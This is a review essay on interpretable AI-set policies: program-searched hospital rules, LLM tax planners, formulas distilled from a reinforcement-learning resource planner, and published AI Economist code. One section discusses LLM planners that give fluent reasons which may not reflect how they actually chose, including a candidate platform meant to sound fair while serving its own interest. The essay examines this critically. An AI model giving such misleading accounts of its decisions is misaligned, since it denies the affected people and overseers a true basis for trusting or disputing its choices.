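| Program | Score | Waiting | Rejection rate | Up-coding rate | Funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-oriented start | 13.580 | 1.784 | 0.068 | 0.758 | 7,288 |
| Best start | 13.607 | 1.674 | 0.058 | 0 | 5,446 |
| Found by search | 13.876 | 1.727 | 0.033 | 0 | 5,481 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the program eliminates up-coding, halves rejections and keeps most of the funds of the profit-oriented program. But compared with the best starting program, which already had no up-coding, the search reduced the rejection rate from 5.8% to 3.3%, barely changed the funds and made waiting slightly longer. When the search began with only a neutral program, it found nothing better. The researchers therefore describe the result as a demonstration of feasibility and say that the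 search refines good ideas that people supply.

Reading the program also reveals a more serious weakness. The search could edit some of the rules for how the simulated staff behave, as well as the administrator's rules. One line in the staff's coding rule subtracts 100 points from any report that exaggerates a patient's complexity by more than 0.20, and Wang and colleagues credit this line with driving up-coding to exactly zero. The search thus changed the staff's own rule, whereas a real administrator would have to give staff a reason not to exaggerate. The result is therefore weak evidence that the bonus and capacity rules would stop up-coding by people who profit from it. Readers can discover this problem because the policy is a program, and it would be very hard to find in a network's weights.

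People can understand a rule without foreseeing its effects. In a separate experiment with the same simulator, more frequent audits cut up-coding from 63.6% to 0.1% under balanced incentives, but staff responded by selecting easier patients more than twice as often. The instruction "audit more cases" is clear but doesn't indicate this effect. A readable program can also be a bad one. When the researchers rewarded profit alone, the search raised up-coding from 75.8% to 80.7%.

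The programs cannot respond to anything outside the approved list, such as how often patients have to return for further treatment. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much this restriction reduces performance, since their results include no neural network for comparison. Some evidence suggests that good readable programs are hard to find. In a longer run of 300 steps, the best score improved only three times, at steps 198, 213 and 273, and the final program did no better overall than the one from the shorter run.

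### Tax schedules from language models

A language model can also set a policy directly. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both the tax planner and the 100 simulated workers who pay the tax. Each worker has a short biography, such as a teacher who supports public spending or an entrepreneur who resents taxes. The planner receives a summary of incomes and welfare, along with the best tax schedules so far, and then changes the rate in each of seven income brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The model's weights don't change, so the planner learns only from the record in its instructions.

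The resulting tax schedule is as readable as an ordinary tax table. A worker who knows her income can calculate her tax and what she would owe on an extra dollar. But the schedule cannot treat two people with the same income differently, even if their needs differ greatly.

Karten and colleagues report that the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates. Their measure of welfare weights each person by 1 divided by her income, so a worker who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as one who earns $200,000. Congress did not design the US rates to maximise that measure, so they are a weak baseline. A schedule that the researchers tuned by trying many small changes raised welfare by 114%.

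That tuned schedule used the same seven brackets and was just as readable, so the gap between 93% and 114% reflects the language model's imperfect search rather than a loss caused by interpretability. Karten and colleagues also write that language models can match deep reinforcement learning while remaining interpretable, but they did not run a planner trained by deep reinforcement learning.

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 50 simulated households over 120 months, and scored each tax system by equality multiplied by productivity. In the long run, its planner did better than US tax rates, a standard formula for optimal taxes, and no tax. The *TaxAgent* study did not compare the planner with a deep network either.

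TaxAgent's rates also change over time. In an example from the paper, the planner keeps the US rates for three months and then raises most of them. The tax on a household with a monthly income of $5,000 would rise from about $755 to about $881. The household could calculate both amounts by hand, though it could not have predicted the increase from the earlier schedule. The current schedule is readable, but the rule that turns economic conditions into a new schedule remains inside the language model.

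### Stated reasons and operative reasons

A language model can give a fluent reason for each schedule. Karten and colleagues treat such reasoning as a source of interpretability, but it makes the policy interpretable only if the stated reason actually influenced the choice. Milani and colleagues' concern about verbal reasons that are convincing but unconnected to the decision is especially relevant here.

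In one of Karten and colleagues' experiments, the planner reached 84.9% of the maximum welfare when its instructions included a sentence telling it to settle on schedules that had scored well, but only 63.0% without that sentence. Its success thus depended heavily on the record of past scores, which suggests that this record may be the actual reason for its choices. A planner could repeat the best-scoring schedule and add a paragraph about fairness to teachers, and the paragraph would read the same whether or not fairness had influenced its choice.

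In another version, workers elected a planner each year after reading the candidates' reasoning and platforms. One candidate worked out which groups would support lower rates for the middle brackets, then wrote in its platform that the plan "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". Voters could therefore see a self-interested motive in the platform itself. But the platform is still text that the model produced, and its candor does not prove that it describes how the model arrived at the rates.

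TaxAgent avoids the problem by giving no reasons. Its instructions ask the planner for seven numbers and tell it, "Keep the thinking process to yourself." They also tell it to build the society it considers best, without specifying what would make a society best. A household therefore learns neither why its rate rose nor what goal the increase serves. Inferring the goal from the rates would be difficult because many goals could produce the same seven numbers.

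Researchers could test stated reasons much as they test other explanations, by changing one thing and predicting the result. Suppose a planner lowers the middle rates and its stated reason is to help teachers. The researchers could remove all the teachers from the simulated population and generate a new schedule. If the rates stayed the same, the reason would be doubtful. They could also falsify the record so that a different schedule seemed to have scored best. If the planner switched to that schedule but its stated reason was still to help teachers, the record would be the better explanation. Neither paper reports such a test, so their evidence supports the claim that the schedules are readable, but whether the stated reasons are faithful remains unknown.

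### When a readable form becomes too long

All these forms can grow too large for anyone to follow. The federal subsidy formula in the pandemic study, for example, has the same log-linear form as the state formulas, but its inputs cover all 51 states and its output has 20 levels. That implies about 10,000 weights, more than the roughly 7,700 in HCRM, a deep network. Trott and colleagues plot the weights only for the state formulas.

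The person affected needs to know how much of the rule she must work through for her own case, as well as the size of the whole rule.

| Policy | Approximate size | Needed for one case |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-bracket income tax | 7 rates and their thresholds | The rates up to her income |
| State restrictions | 620 weights and baselines | 120 of them |
| Federal subsidy | 10,000 weights | All of them |
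| AMenuNet auction | Up to 1,024 allocations | All of them, since any could win |
| Hospital rule for delaying patients | 13 terms and 2 thresholds | All of them, and how the simulator calculates each term |

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the best mechanism for selling several goods may need a menu whose complexity grows exponentially. A computer could pick the best option for a bidder from such a menu, but she would then have to trust the computer.

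The hospital rule shows that even a short text can be hard to follow. It adds up signals with names such as "margin pressure" and "fatigue pressure", compares the total with a threshold, then does the same with nearly the same signals for a second comparison. The names suggest what the signals mean, but the simulator calculates them elsewhere, so a patient who wanted to know why she had to wait would need those calculations as well as the rule. Wang, Xu and colleagues treat the program as auditable because of its form, but did not ask auditors to predict what it would do.

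Designers can make a long rule easier to use by dividing it into parts that most people can ignore. If an income tax had 50 brackets, someone whose income reached only the third could ignore the other 47. The federal subsidy formula has no such parts, because the payment to a worker in Vermont depends on infections, deaths and unemployment in every other state.

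## Can a powerful policy be trained first and simplified afterwards?

Most of the studies that restricted policies to formulas, programs or tax tables never trained an unrestricted planner on the same problem, so they could not measure how much the restriction reduced performance. Researchers can instead train a network without restrictions, study what it does, write a simple rule that behaves similarly, and compare the two. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* and tested both policies on people. Their article is the published version of the common-pool study, whose planner stopped making offers to players who kept everything and later let them back into the game.

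### Why this planner had a memory

In the common-pool game, the units that players return grow by 40%, and the pool can hold at most 200. If everyone keeps two sevenths of what they receive, about 29%, the remaining five sevenths grow back to the original amount and the pool can last indefinitely. If a player keeps more, they gain at the other players' expense.

The hand-made rules in the study mix two ways of dividing the pool. The offer to player *i* is

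*e*ᵢ = *m* × *R*/4 + (1 − *m*) × *R* × *c*ᵢ/*C*,

where *R* is the size of the pool, *c*ᵢ is what the player returned in the previous round, and *C* is what all four players returned. With *m* = 1, everyone receives an equal share, and with *m* = 0, offers are proportional to returns.

These rules hand out the whole pool every round, so the next pool is 1.4 × *C* unless it reaches the limit of 200. Below that limit, the proportional rule gives each player exactly 1.4 times what she returned, regardless of what the others returned. But if she returns nothing even once, her next offer is zero. She then has nothing to return, so all her later offers are zero too.

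To let such a player back in, a planner has to respond to something other than her latest return, so Koster and colleagues gave their network a memory, which let its offers depend on the whole history of the game. They also trained a version without memory and tested it with 40 groups of people, but report only that it performed similarly and was slightly less effective. This comparison, which the Democratic AI study lacks, suggests that memory added little even in a game that seemed to need it. However, the version without memory still received the previous round's offers and returns as inputs.

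### What the planner achieved

The virtual players used in training imitated people from 537 earlier games. In the first experiment, 640 new participants then played in groups of four for 40 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds. Forty groups played under each of four policies: the equal rule, the proportional rule, an even mixture of the two (*m* = ½) and the planner.

| Policy | Gini coefficient of earnings | Games that lasted 40 rounds with at least one active player | Games that lasted 40 rounds with all four active |
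|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Planner | Just over 0.2 | 65% | About 36% |

Groups kept about 150% more under the planner than under the proportional rule, the most productive of the hand-made rules. The equal and mixed rules produced little inequality mainly because their pools often ran out early and nobody earned much. The planner kept all four players active to the end in only slightly more games than the mixed rule did, so its main advantage was higher earnings.

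The planner's reward did not favour equality, but among the games that lasted to the end under the planner, groups that earned more also tended to be more equal (the correlation between earnings and the Gini coefficient was −0.5). Under the proportional rule, groups that earned more tended to be less equal (a correlation of +0.69).

### From the network to a formula

Koster and colleagues first plotted how unequal each offer was against the size of the pool. The proportional rule's offers were typically very unequal, while the planner's became more equal as the pool filled up. This pattern alone does not prove that the planner responded to the pool, because groups in which everyone returns a lot will have both a full pool and similar claims on it. The test with false pool sizes showed that the planner did respond to the pool, since its generosity changed when only that input changed.

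They also measured how long exclusions lasted and compared each offer with the player's returns in the four rounds before and after it. They concluded from these analyses that a good rule should reward contributors when resources are scarce, share more equally when resources are plentiful, and give excluded players a way back.

They wrote this as a formula by letting *m* depend on the size of the pool:

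*m* = (*R*/200)ᵏ.

The researchers tried 101 values of the exponent *k* on the virtual players and kept the one that produced the highest total earnings, *k* = 22. They called the result the interpolating baseline because it moves between the proportional and equal rules. With such a high exponent, nearly all of the shift towards equal sharing happens when the pool is close to its limit. The weight on equal sharing is 1 when the pool holds 200 units, 0.32 at 190, 0.10 at 180 and less than 0.01 at 160. In simulations, sharing equally at lower levels worked badly because the players who came back received too little to participate properly.

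Suppose player D returned nothing in the previous round, and A, B and C supplied 40%, 33% and 27% of the returns. The table shows what the formula offers at three levels of the pool.

| Player | Returned → offered, pool of 200 | Returned → offered, pool of 189 | Returned → offered, pool of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 → 50 | 54 → 67.4 | 30 → 42 |
| B | 50 → 50 | 45 → 58.5 | 25 → 35 |
| C | 40 → 50 | 36 → 49.5 | 20 → 28 |
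| D | 0 → 50 | 0 → 13.6 | 0 → less than 0.0001 |

When the pool is full, *m* = 1 and everyone receives 200/4 = 50 units. When it holds 105 units, *m* = (105/200)²² is less than one millionth, so A receives 105 × 0.4 = 42 units and D receives almost nothing.

Whether D can rejoin the game then depends on the others. In the experiment, players could return only whole units, so an offer below 1 was useless to her. The formula gives her at least 1 unit only when the pool exceeds about 169. If the other three returned everything, the pool would pass that level in two rounds. If they returned 80%, it would take five. If they each kept two sevenths, the pool would stay at 105 and D would remain excluded for the rest of the game.

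The formula allocates the whole pool, so last round's returns also determine the pool's current size. Those four numbers are therefore enough to calculate every offer. Koster and colleagues used a network with memory to find this rule, which uses only the previous round's returns.

### How people fared under the formula

In the second experiment, 40 groups played under each of three policies: the proportional rule, the hand-built formula and the planner. People earned more under the formula and the planner than under the proportional rule, and more of them stayed active. The formula matched the planner's earnings with less inequality, though 40 groups per policy could have been too few to detect a modest difference in earnings. The reported test statistic for inequality implies that a randomly chosen group under the planner was more unequal than a randomly chosen group under the formula about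 74% of the time.

Koster and colleagues then trained new virtual players on all 990 games they had collected and used these players to train a second planner. In the third experiment, 80 groups played under this planner and 80 under the formula. The new planner's advantage in earnings was modest. Judging from the test statistics, a randomly chosen planner group earned more than a randomly chosen formula group about 61% of the time and was more unequal about 76% of the time.

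This is one of the few measurements with human players that bear on how much performance is lost by using an interpretable policy, and it probably overstates the loss. The new planner had learned from almost twice as many games, while the formula kept the exponent that the researchers had chosen using the older virtual players. They could have retuned the exponent on the new virtual players, or studied the new planner to revise the formula.

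The formula did not reproduce the first planner's link between offers and same-round returns, because the formula depends on the previous round's returns. Most exclusions were short under both the planner and the formula.

In the second and third experiments, players rated eight statements about the policy on a five-point scale after the game. Those who played under the formula rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes in the Democratic AI study, because each player experienced only one policy and did not choose between two.

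The players also received different explanations. Those under the formula read that the "manager" would tend to give to everyone when the pool was large and would favour those who had returned the most when it was small. Those under the planner read only that the manager aimed to help all players make as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues deliberately made this message less informative. The higher ratings could therefore reflect the formula, its explanation or both. A third group that played under the planner and read an accurate description of how it behaved would have helped to separate these effects.

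Even the better explanation left out the important fact that "a lot" meant an almost full pool. A player who saw 160 units in a pool of 200 could reasonably think that this was plenty and that she would receive an offer whatever she had returned, but at that level the formula is more than 99% proportional.

A fourth experiment showed that people can learn to do better under a policy. Groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose between the first game and the last under the second planner but fell under the proportional rule. The experiment did not include the formula, so it is unknown whether players would also do better under it with practice.

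### Distillation as a procedure

Koster and colleagues chose the formula's exponent by how much players earned, without fitting it to the planner's offers. Distillation, in the stricter sense, fits a simpler policy to the behaviour of a trained one. It usually has four steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record the situations it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Choose a readable form, such as a decision tree, a list of if–then rules or a regression formula.
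3. Fit that form to the records, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Measure how often the simple policy matches the original in new situations, and run it on its own to see how well it performs.

The third step matters because a simple policy usually cannot copy everything. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, use a quantity called the advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*). This is the total reward expected after action *a* in situation *s*, minus the reward expected if the original policy chooses the action. Their method looks for a simple policy *π* that maximises

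Σ *π*(*a*|*s*) *A*(*s*, *a*) − *η* Σ [*π*(*a*|*s*) − *π*ᴱ(*a*|*s*)]²,

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the simple policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *π*ᴱ is the original policy. The first sum penalises costly mistakes, the second penalises any difference from the original, and *η* sets the balance between them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that departing from the planner's decision lowers expected earnings by 2 units when the common pool is full and by 200 when it is nearly empty. If a short rule can match the planner in only one of these cases, plain imitation weights both mistakes equally. The advantage term gives the second mistake 100 times the weight of the first, so the method would choose the rule that matches the planner when the pool is nearly empty.

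Dispoto and colleagues record the original policy's behaviour once and derive the simple policy from those records. Some older methods let the simple policy act and repeatedly query the original for the action it would take in the resulting situations. Fixed records are useful when the original is no longer available, but they may not include the situations that the simple policy reaches through its own mistakes.

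They tested their method by fitting linear policies to three trained systems. In a simulated balancing task, where small errors quickly lead to failure, adding the advantage term gave higher and more consistent rewards than imitation alone. In a task where a car had to be driven out of a valley, imitation alone was enough. The third system, based on decision trees, traded a financial asset. The weights of its linear policy suggested a short rule, which was to buy when the best current offers to buy covered more units than the best offers to sell, and to bet on a fall in price when the reverse was true. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

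The study reports how well the linear policies performed, but not how often they chose the same actions as the originals. It is therefore better evidence that a simple policy can replace a complex one than that the simple policy explains the complex one faithfully. The profits also came from the linear policy, which used many inputs, and the study does not report running the one-line trading rule by itself.

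*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) shortens lists of rules by exploiting ties between equally good actions. In one example, a simulated agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid to reach the top right corner. From most squares, moving up is as good as moving right. If the method may choose either action, it can cover many squares with a single rule. A second stage then runs the rules and refines them where mistakes hurt performance.

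This causes a problem for policies that divide money, because very different divisions can earn the same total reward, as in the last round of the public goods game. A method that treats such divisions as interchangeable could pick whichever one makes the rule shorter. Weighting errors by the advantage would not prevent this, since the advantage measures only the effect on the total. To protect individual players, researchers would also have to measure how closely the simple rule reproduces each person's share.

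### Rules based on wealth and connections

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* measures errors in people's shares directly. In its simulation, equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating, but with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. In networks where a few people have many connections, the planner brought cooperation close to 100% and the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

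The researchers first studied networks in which everyone has the same number of connections. They set each of the planner's inputs to zero in turn and found that people's accumulated wealth influenced its decisions most. They then described each division as a mixture of three simpler ones: equal shares, shares proportional to contributions, and everything for the person at the centre of the pool. They used least squares to find the mixture closest to the planner's decision in each of 40,000 recorded cases.

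To obtain a rule, they sorted the pools into 14 bands by their members' average wealth and assigned each band the average mixture of its pools. In the poorest band, the rule is 55% proportional and 40% equal, and the rest goes to the person at the centre. In every other band, it is at least 86% proportional.

Each person's share under this rule differs from their share under the planner by 0.7 percentage points on average. In the poorest band the difference is 7 points, about a third of the average share when five people divide a pool. The rule therefore explains the planner least accurately for the poorest people, whom a wrong prediction would harm most.

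This rule worked well in networks where everyone had the same number of connections, but worse in others. The researchers therefore built a second rule that also uses how many connections the person at the centre has. This rule is a table of 46 combinations of wealth and connections, each with three weights, or 138 numbers. Someone could look up a single case in it, but the whole table is much harder to grasp than a formula with one exponent.

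The table also lets readers ask questions that would be hard to ask about a network. If the person at the centre has only two connections, the rule reserves 47% of the pool for her when the members' average wealth is between 67 and 253, but only 14% when it is below 67. The researchers interpret this reserved share as protection against poverty for people with few connections. If that were its main purpose, we would expect the share to be largest when the members are poorest.

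The second rule's shares differed from the planner's by 1.3 percentage points on average, yet the rule was more reliable. The researchers tested both on newly generated networks for 20,000 steps, 100 times the length of a training episode. Under the planner, cooperation eventually declined and inequality rose in two of the four types of network. Under the rule, cooperation stayed high and inequality relatively low in all four. The rule may have been more reliable because averaging over thousands of decisions removed behaviour that suited only the training networks, but the study does not test this explanation.

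These results come entirely from simulated people, who copy a neighbour's behaviour with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff. No human has played under either rule. The study also depends partly on the earlier one, because one of the planner's three teachers was a version of the interpolating formula, which people had derived from an earlier network. With only the equal and proportional rules as teachers, none of eight training runs succeeded, and cooperation averaged 61%.

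The rules from the two studies also differ on what to do when resources are scarce. The interpolating formula abandons equal sharing when the pool is low, while the wealth-based rule gives equal sharing its largest weight in the poorest pools. The difference may come from the games. In the network game, people have their own savings and cannot contribute if these fall below a minimum, so a little help can keep them contributing. A principle taken from one trained planner may therefore be wrong for a slightly different economy.

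### When simplification stops at a description

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) returned to the public goods game in *HCMD-zero* and trained a planner to win votes against copies of itself, without a hand-made rival. They went through seven cycles of collecting human data and retraining. They then drew heat maps of the head player's share, much like the beach plots for HCRM, and saw a similar threshold.

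The maps also show how the planner changed during training. When tail players had 8 coins each and gave 2, a head player who gave nothing received about 17% of the fund under the fourth version of the planner and 6.1% under the last. The final planner won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.06).

Those votes were for the network; Balaguer and colleagues did not write the threshold into a formula and let people play under it. A formula that won as many votes would have made the network unnecessary. Any shortfall would have indicated how much of the planner's appeal the heat maps had missed.

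They also write that their analysis would have been impossible if the network had had a memory. Koster and colleagues later found a partial workaround. They could not chart every decision their planner made, but they formed a hypothesis about what it responded to, turned that into a formula and tested the formula by itself.

Other planners would need different kinds of simple rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* mentions work by McKee and colleagues (2023), who trained a planner to promote cooperation by recommending changes to people's social connections. Mixtures of equal and proportional shares cannot describe this policy because it recommends who should interact with whom. "Connect people who cooperated in the last round" is a readable candidate rule, but researchers would have to test it on people to learn whether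 it preserved the planner's benefits.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

Suppose that player D has received nothing and the pool holds 105 units. According to the interpolating formula, she will get no usable offer until the pool exceeds about 169. If the planner still makes the decisions, the formula is being used to explain the planner, and this prediction may well be false, since the planner typically made a new offer after one to five rounds. D could plan badly if she relied on it. For this use, researchers would have to check how accurately the formula predicts the planner's offers to each player, and high earnings under the formula would be irrelevant.

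If the formula makes the decisions, the same statement is true, and an official who adopted the formula would not have to vouch for the network. The formula no longer has to match the planner, and any differences could even be improvements, as the lower inequality suggests. What matters is how people fare under the formula, which Koster and colleagues measured in 120 human groups.

Replacing the network also makes the policy easier to justify. The planner's designers could only say that it was "presumably" coaxing players back. The formula's designers can explain that they made equal sharing depend on the pool in order to rebuild the resource before sharing it more widely. D can dispute that reason, for example by arguing that her return to the game should not depend entirely on how much three other people choose to keep.

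The justification for the exponent is less clear. If D asked why it is 22 and not 10, which would have readmitted her at a much lower level of the pool, the official could say only that 22 produced the highest earnings among virtual players. The experiments with people tested no other exponent. Games with different exponents would provide a better answer, and would be far easier to run and interpret than tests of thousands of network weights.

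It is also uncertain how much the network contributed. Once the researchers decided that *m* should depend on the size of the pool, they could find the exponent using only the virtual players. An economist might have thought of making *m* depend on the size of the pool without seeing the planner. Koster and colleagues describe their approach as "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers", but they did not compare it with policymakers who had the same virtual players and no trained planner to study.

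## What does publishing code and data reveal, and to whom?

Designers who use a network to set policy, rather than replacing it with a formula, can still publish the code and data behind it. Tacchetti and colleagues list this as one way to deal with opaque policies, citing the AI Economist, whose team they credit with "transparently releasing data and code". Readers can learn much from the release about how the tax planner was developed, but less about why a particular worker pays a particular rate.

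### A small economy and its tax planner

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) simulated four or ten workers who move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each worker learns by reinforcement learning to earn coins without too much labour. The workers specialised without being programmed to do so. The less skilled gathered and sold materials, and the most skilled bought them and built houses.

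Each game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven fixed income brackets. Rates range from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The planner sees market prices, last year's incomes and what everyone owns, but not how skilled anyone is.

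In one version, the planner's reward was total income multiplied by equality, where

equality = 1 − [*N* / (*N* − 1)] × Gini coefficient

and *N* is the number of workers. An economy that earns 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5 scores 500, and one that earns 800 coins with an equality of 0.7 scores 560. This planner would therefore give up a fifth of all income for that gain in equality. In the other version, the reward was a sum of the workers' welfare that gave more weight to those with less.

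Training such a planner is unstable because the workers adapt to the taxes while the planner adapts to the workers. Workers that face very high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers learn without taxes for 50 million steps, then exposed them to random taxes, and gradually let the planner optimize its own objective during another billion steps.

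They first tried the method in a simpler economy, in which 100 workers each make one decision and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best rates. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the full simulation, income times equality was more than 12% higher under the planner than under the formula with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten. On the other objective, the gains were about 8% and 2%. An earlier preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), had reported a gain of 16%.

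A comparison like this depends on how well the researchers treat the rival. Saez's formula sets the marginal rate at

(1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*),

where *G* is the weight society gives to people above that income, *a* describes how incomes are spread, and *e* is the elasticity of income. With invented values of 0.4 for *G* and 2 for *a*, the rate is about 26% if the elasticity is 0.87, but only 9% if it is 3. The usual statistical method gave Zheng and colleagues an estimate of about 0.87 for the four-worker economy. They tried many values, found that about 3 produced the highest welfare, and used that one. The formula thus competed at its best, which makes the planner's advantage more credible, at least in this simulator.

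### What a worker can read

Every worker in the simulation sees the current tax rates and can calculate her tax from them, but the rule that selects the rates is inside a neural network, as with TaxAgent. This network outputs probabilities for different rates, so the same economic conditions can lead to different tax schedules.

A worker who knows only the tax on her own bracket can't tell how the whole schedule affects her income. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither had an income near that bracket. The most skilled worker had bought fewer materials from them, and prices had fallen.

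She would not find the reason for the schedule in the table either. Zheng and colleagues write that "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the learned schedules. They take the schedules' peculiarities as evidence that the planner adapts to each economy, and suggest that simpler tax policies achieve lower welfare. But the planner's schedule has the same seven brackets as the US federal schedule they compared it with, and is just as easy to apply. It lacks a justification, such as the principle that people with higher incomes should pay higher rates.

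Repeated training offers some reassurance that the rates are not arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between the schedules from different training runs. The median was 0.15 for runs with the same economy and objective, and 0.57 for runs with different ones. If the measure covers the seven rates, these distances are equivalent to gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points in every bracket. An official could therefore tell a taxpayer that her rate resulted mostly from the economy and the objective, and only slightly from chance.

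### Questions raised by the strange tax rates

Tacchetti and colleagues describe the learned policy as one with marginal rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% for people on lower incomes, and they doubt that voters would accept it. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' article. In the four-worker economy it analyses most closely, the highest average rates fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets directly below and above. David Parkes co-wrote both articles, so the difference is unlikely to be a misunderstanding. The two may describe different experiments, since the planner learned different taxes in different economies. Anyone with the released data can look up the schedules, which is a modest benefit of publication.

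A high tax rate on low incomes is also less harsh than it sounds when the revenue goes back to everyone equally. Suppose the rate is 80% on the first 39 coins and 50% on everything above that. The table uses four invented incomes.

| Income | Tax | Equal share of revenue | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.0 | 59.6 | +43.6 |
| 30 | 24.0 | 59.6 | +35.6 |
| 50 | 36.7 | 59.6 | +22.9 |
| 300 | 161.7 | 59.6 | −102.1 |

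The poorest worker gains the most but faces the highest marginal rate, so her objection would instead be that she keeps little of any additional coin she earns.

How much of an extra coin a worker loses to tax depends on the size of the population. With four workers, she gets back a quarter of the tax she pays, so an 80% rate takes only 60% of the coin. With ten workers it takes 72%, and in a country of millions it takes almost the full 80%. Some of the very high rates might therefore result from the economy being so small. The gains over Saez's formula were also smaller with ten workers than with four. Anyone with the simulator can add workers, retrain the planner and see whether the rates fall.

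The rates at the top can be tested in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues cut off the distribution of skills at a maximum, so their economy has fewer very productive people than the theoretical distribution it is based on. They report that this is why Saez's formula gave lower rates for higher incomes in their simulation. The cut-off could also have influenced the network. A critic who thinks it did can change the distribution and train the network again without understanding any of its weights, though she needs programming skills and enough computing power for a billion steps.

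### What a team can publish

Readers can use each kind of published material to answer a different question. The table compares the public descriptions of two releases, one from the AI Economist and one from the Democratic AI study, which produced HCRM.

| Material | Question it lets an outsider answer | AI Economist | Democratic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Does the result survive other assumptions about the economy? | Yes | Not listed |
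| Training code | Would another reward or another run produce a different rule? | Yes | Not listed |
| Trained weights | What would the planner decide in a case I choose? | Yes | Not listed |
| Data on human players | Did people behave and vote as the article reports? | Only simulated workers | Yes |
| Logs of simulated games | What happened, step by step, in a particular run? | Yes | Not listed |
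| Analysis code | Do the published figures follow from the data? | Yes | Yes |

The data deposit *The AI Economist* (2021) takes up about 20 gigabytes once unpacked. It contains the settings and training history of every run, the final networks of the workers and the planner, and detailed logs of 40 games per run. Since the team trained 80 tax planners across its economies and objectives, the logs should cover about 32,000 yearly tax schedules. The deposit also includes the runs used to choose the elasticity, so a sceptic can check whether the comparison with Saez's formula was fair. According to the deposit's description, the data and the public code can together regenerate every figure in the article.

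Koster and colleagues published much less material, but in a form that is easier to use. Their repository has a notebook that loads the data when the reader runs its cells in order. According to the university record of the article, the material includes all human data and the code for reproducing the figures. Neither the repository's description nor the university record mentions the trained planner or its training code.

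A reader with the data could count the votes between HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule and try to work out which of the two published totals is right.

The same material may not show what HCRM would have paid the third tail player in the worked example. A reader could look in the data for a group with the same contributions, but if there was none, she would need the planner's weights. The weights file would have been tiny compared with the AI Economist's deposit, and anyone could have used it to compute the payout for any set of contributions.

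To learn whether HCRM's threshold was a response to people's real preferences or to an error in the virtual players, an outsider would need the virtual players as well as the weights. She could then change how the players vote, retrain the planner and see whether the threshold disappeared.

### Who has used the releases

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three checks that use a study's original data from replication, which applies similar methods to new data. In the three checks, an outsider reruns the original code, rebuilds the analysis from the paper's description, or tests whether the results hold under other reasonable analytical choices. With the Democratic AI release, outsiders can rerun the code for the figures and test other analyses, such as leaving out groups in which a player hardly contributed. Replicating the voting result would require new players and either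 the original planner or a newly trained one.

An outsider can also train the AI Economist again to produce new data. No independent team appears to have published a full rerun of the tax experiments or an error found using the released files, though unpublished attempts may exist. The lack of reported errors is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Other researchers have built on the code. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, extended the simulator to compare systems of government and published the extended version. Such work shows that an outsider can understand the program well enough to change it, but it doesn't test the original result, because the new economy has different rules.

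Others have criticised the design without reporting a rerun. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the AI Economist's trading system rules out some interesting possibilities, such as different prices in regions where a material is scarce or plentiful. It also notes that workers trained as separate networks would each have to discover trade for themselves. In the AI Economist, all workers share the same weights, so what one learns is immediately available to the others. This could matter for taxes, since real people don't all learn a new way to avoid tax at the same moment. The AI Economist article describes both features, so a careful reader could have made these criticisms without seeing the code.

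Published code also needs maintenance. Zheng and colleagues' repository, *Foundation + AI Economist*, has been read-only since its owner archived it in November 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists a complaint from a user who got stuck installing the package in the first step of the basic tutorial. One complaint doesn't prove that the program no longer works. But a government that relied on a learned policy for ten years would have to keep the code running for as long as people could appeal decisions based on the policy.

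None of this material suits a taxpayer without technical training. Salesforce's later pandemic study, *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, came with code, an interactive demo and a "simulation card" that documents the simulator. A demo lets people try cases without programming, but only with the settings its makers included, so a person who suspects a wrong assumption elsewhere in the model has to rely on someone who can read the code.

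### The argument about source code

Zheng and colleagues hope that open code will allow a broad public to inspect and debate policies. They warn that someone could manipulate a future version of the simulation to increase inequality, then avoid responsibility by pointing to the AI system's result. They want the code behind any real policy based on such simulations to be open to inspection.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding the user of an automated system to account.

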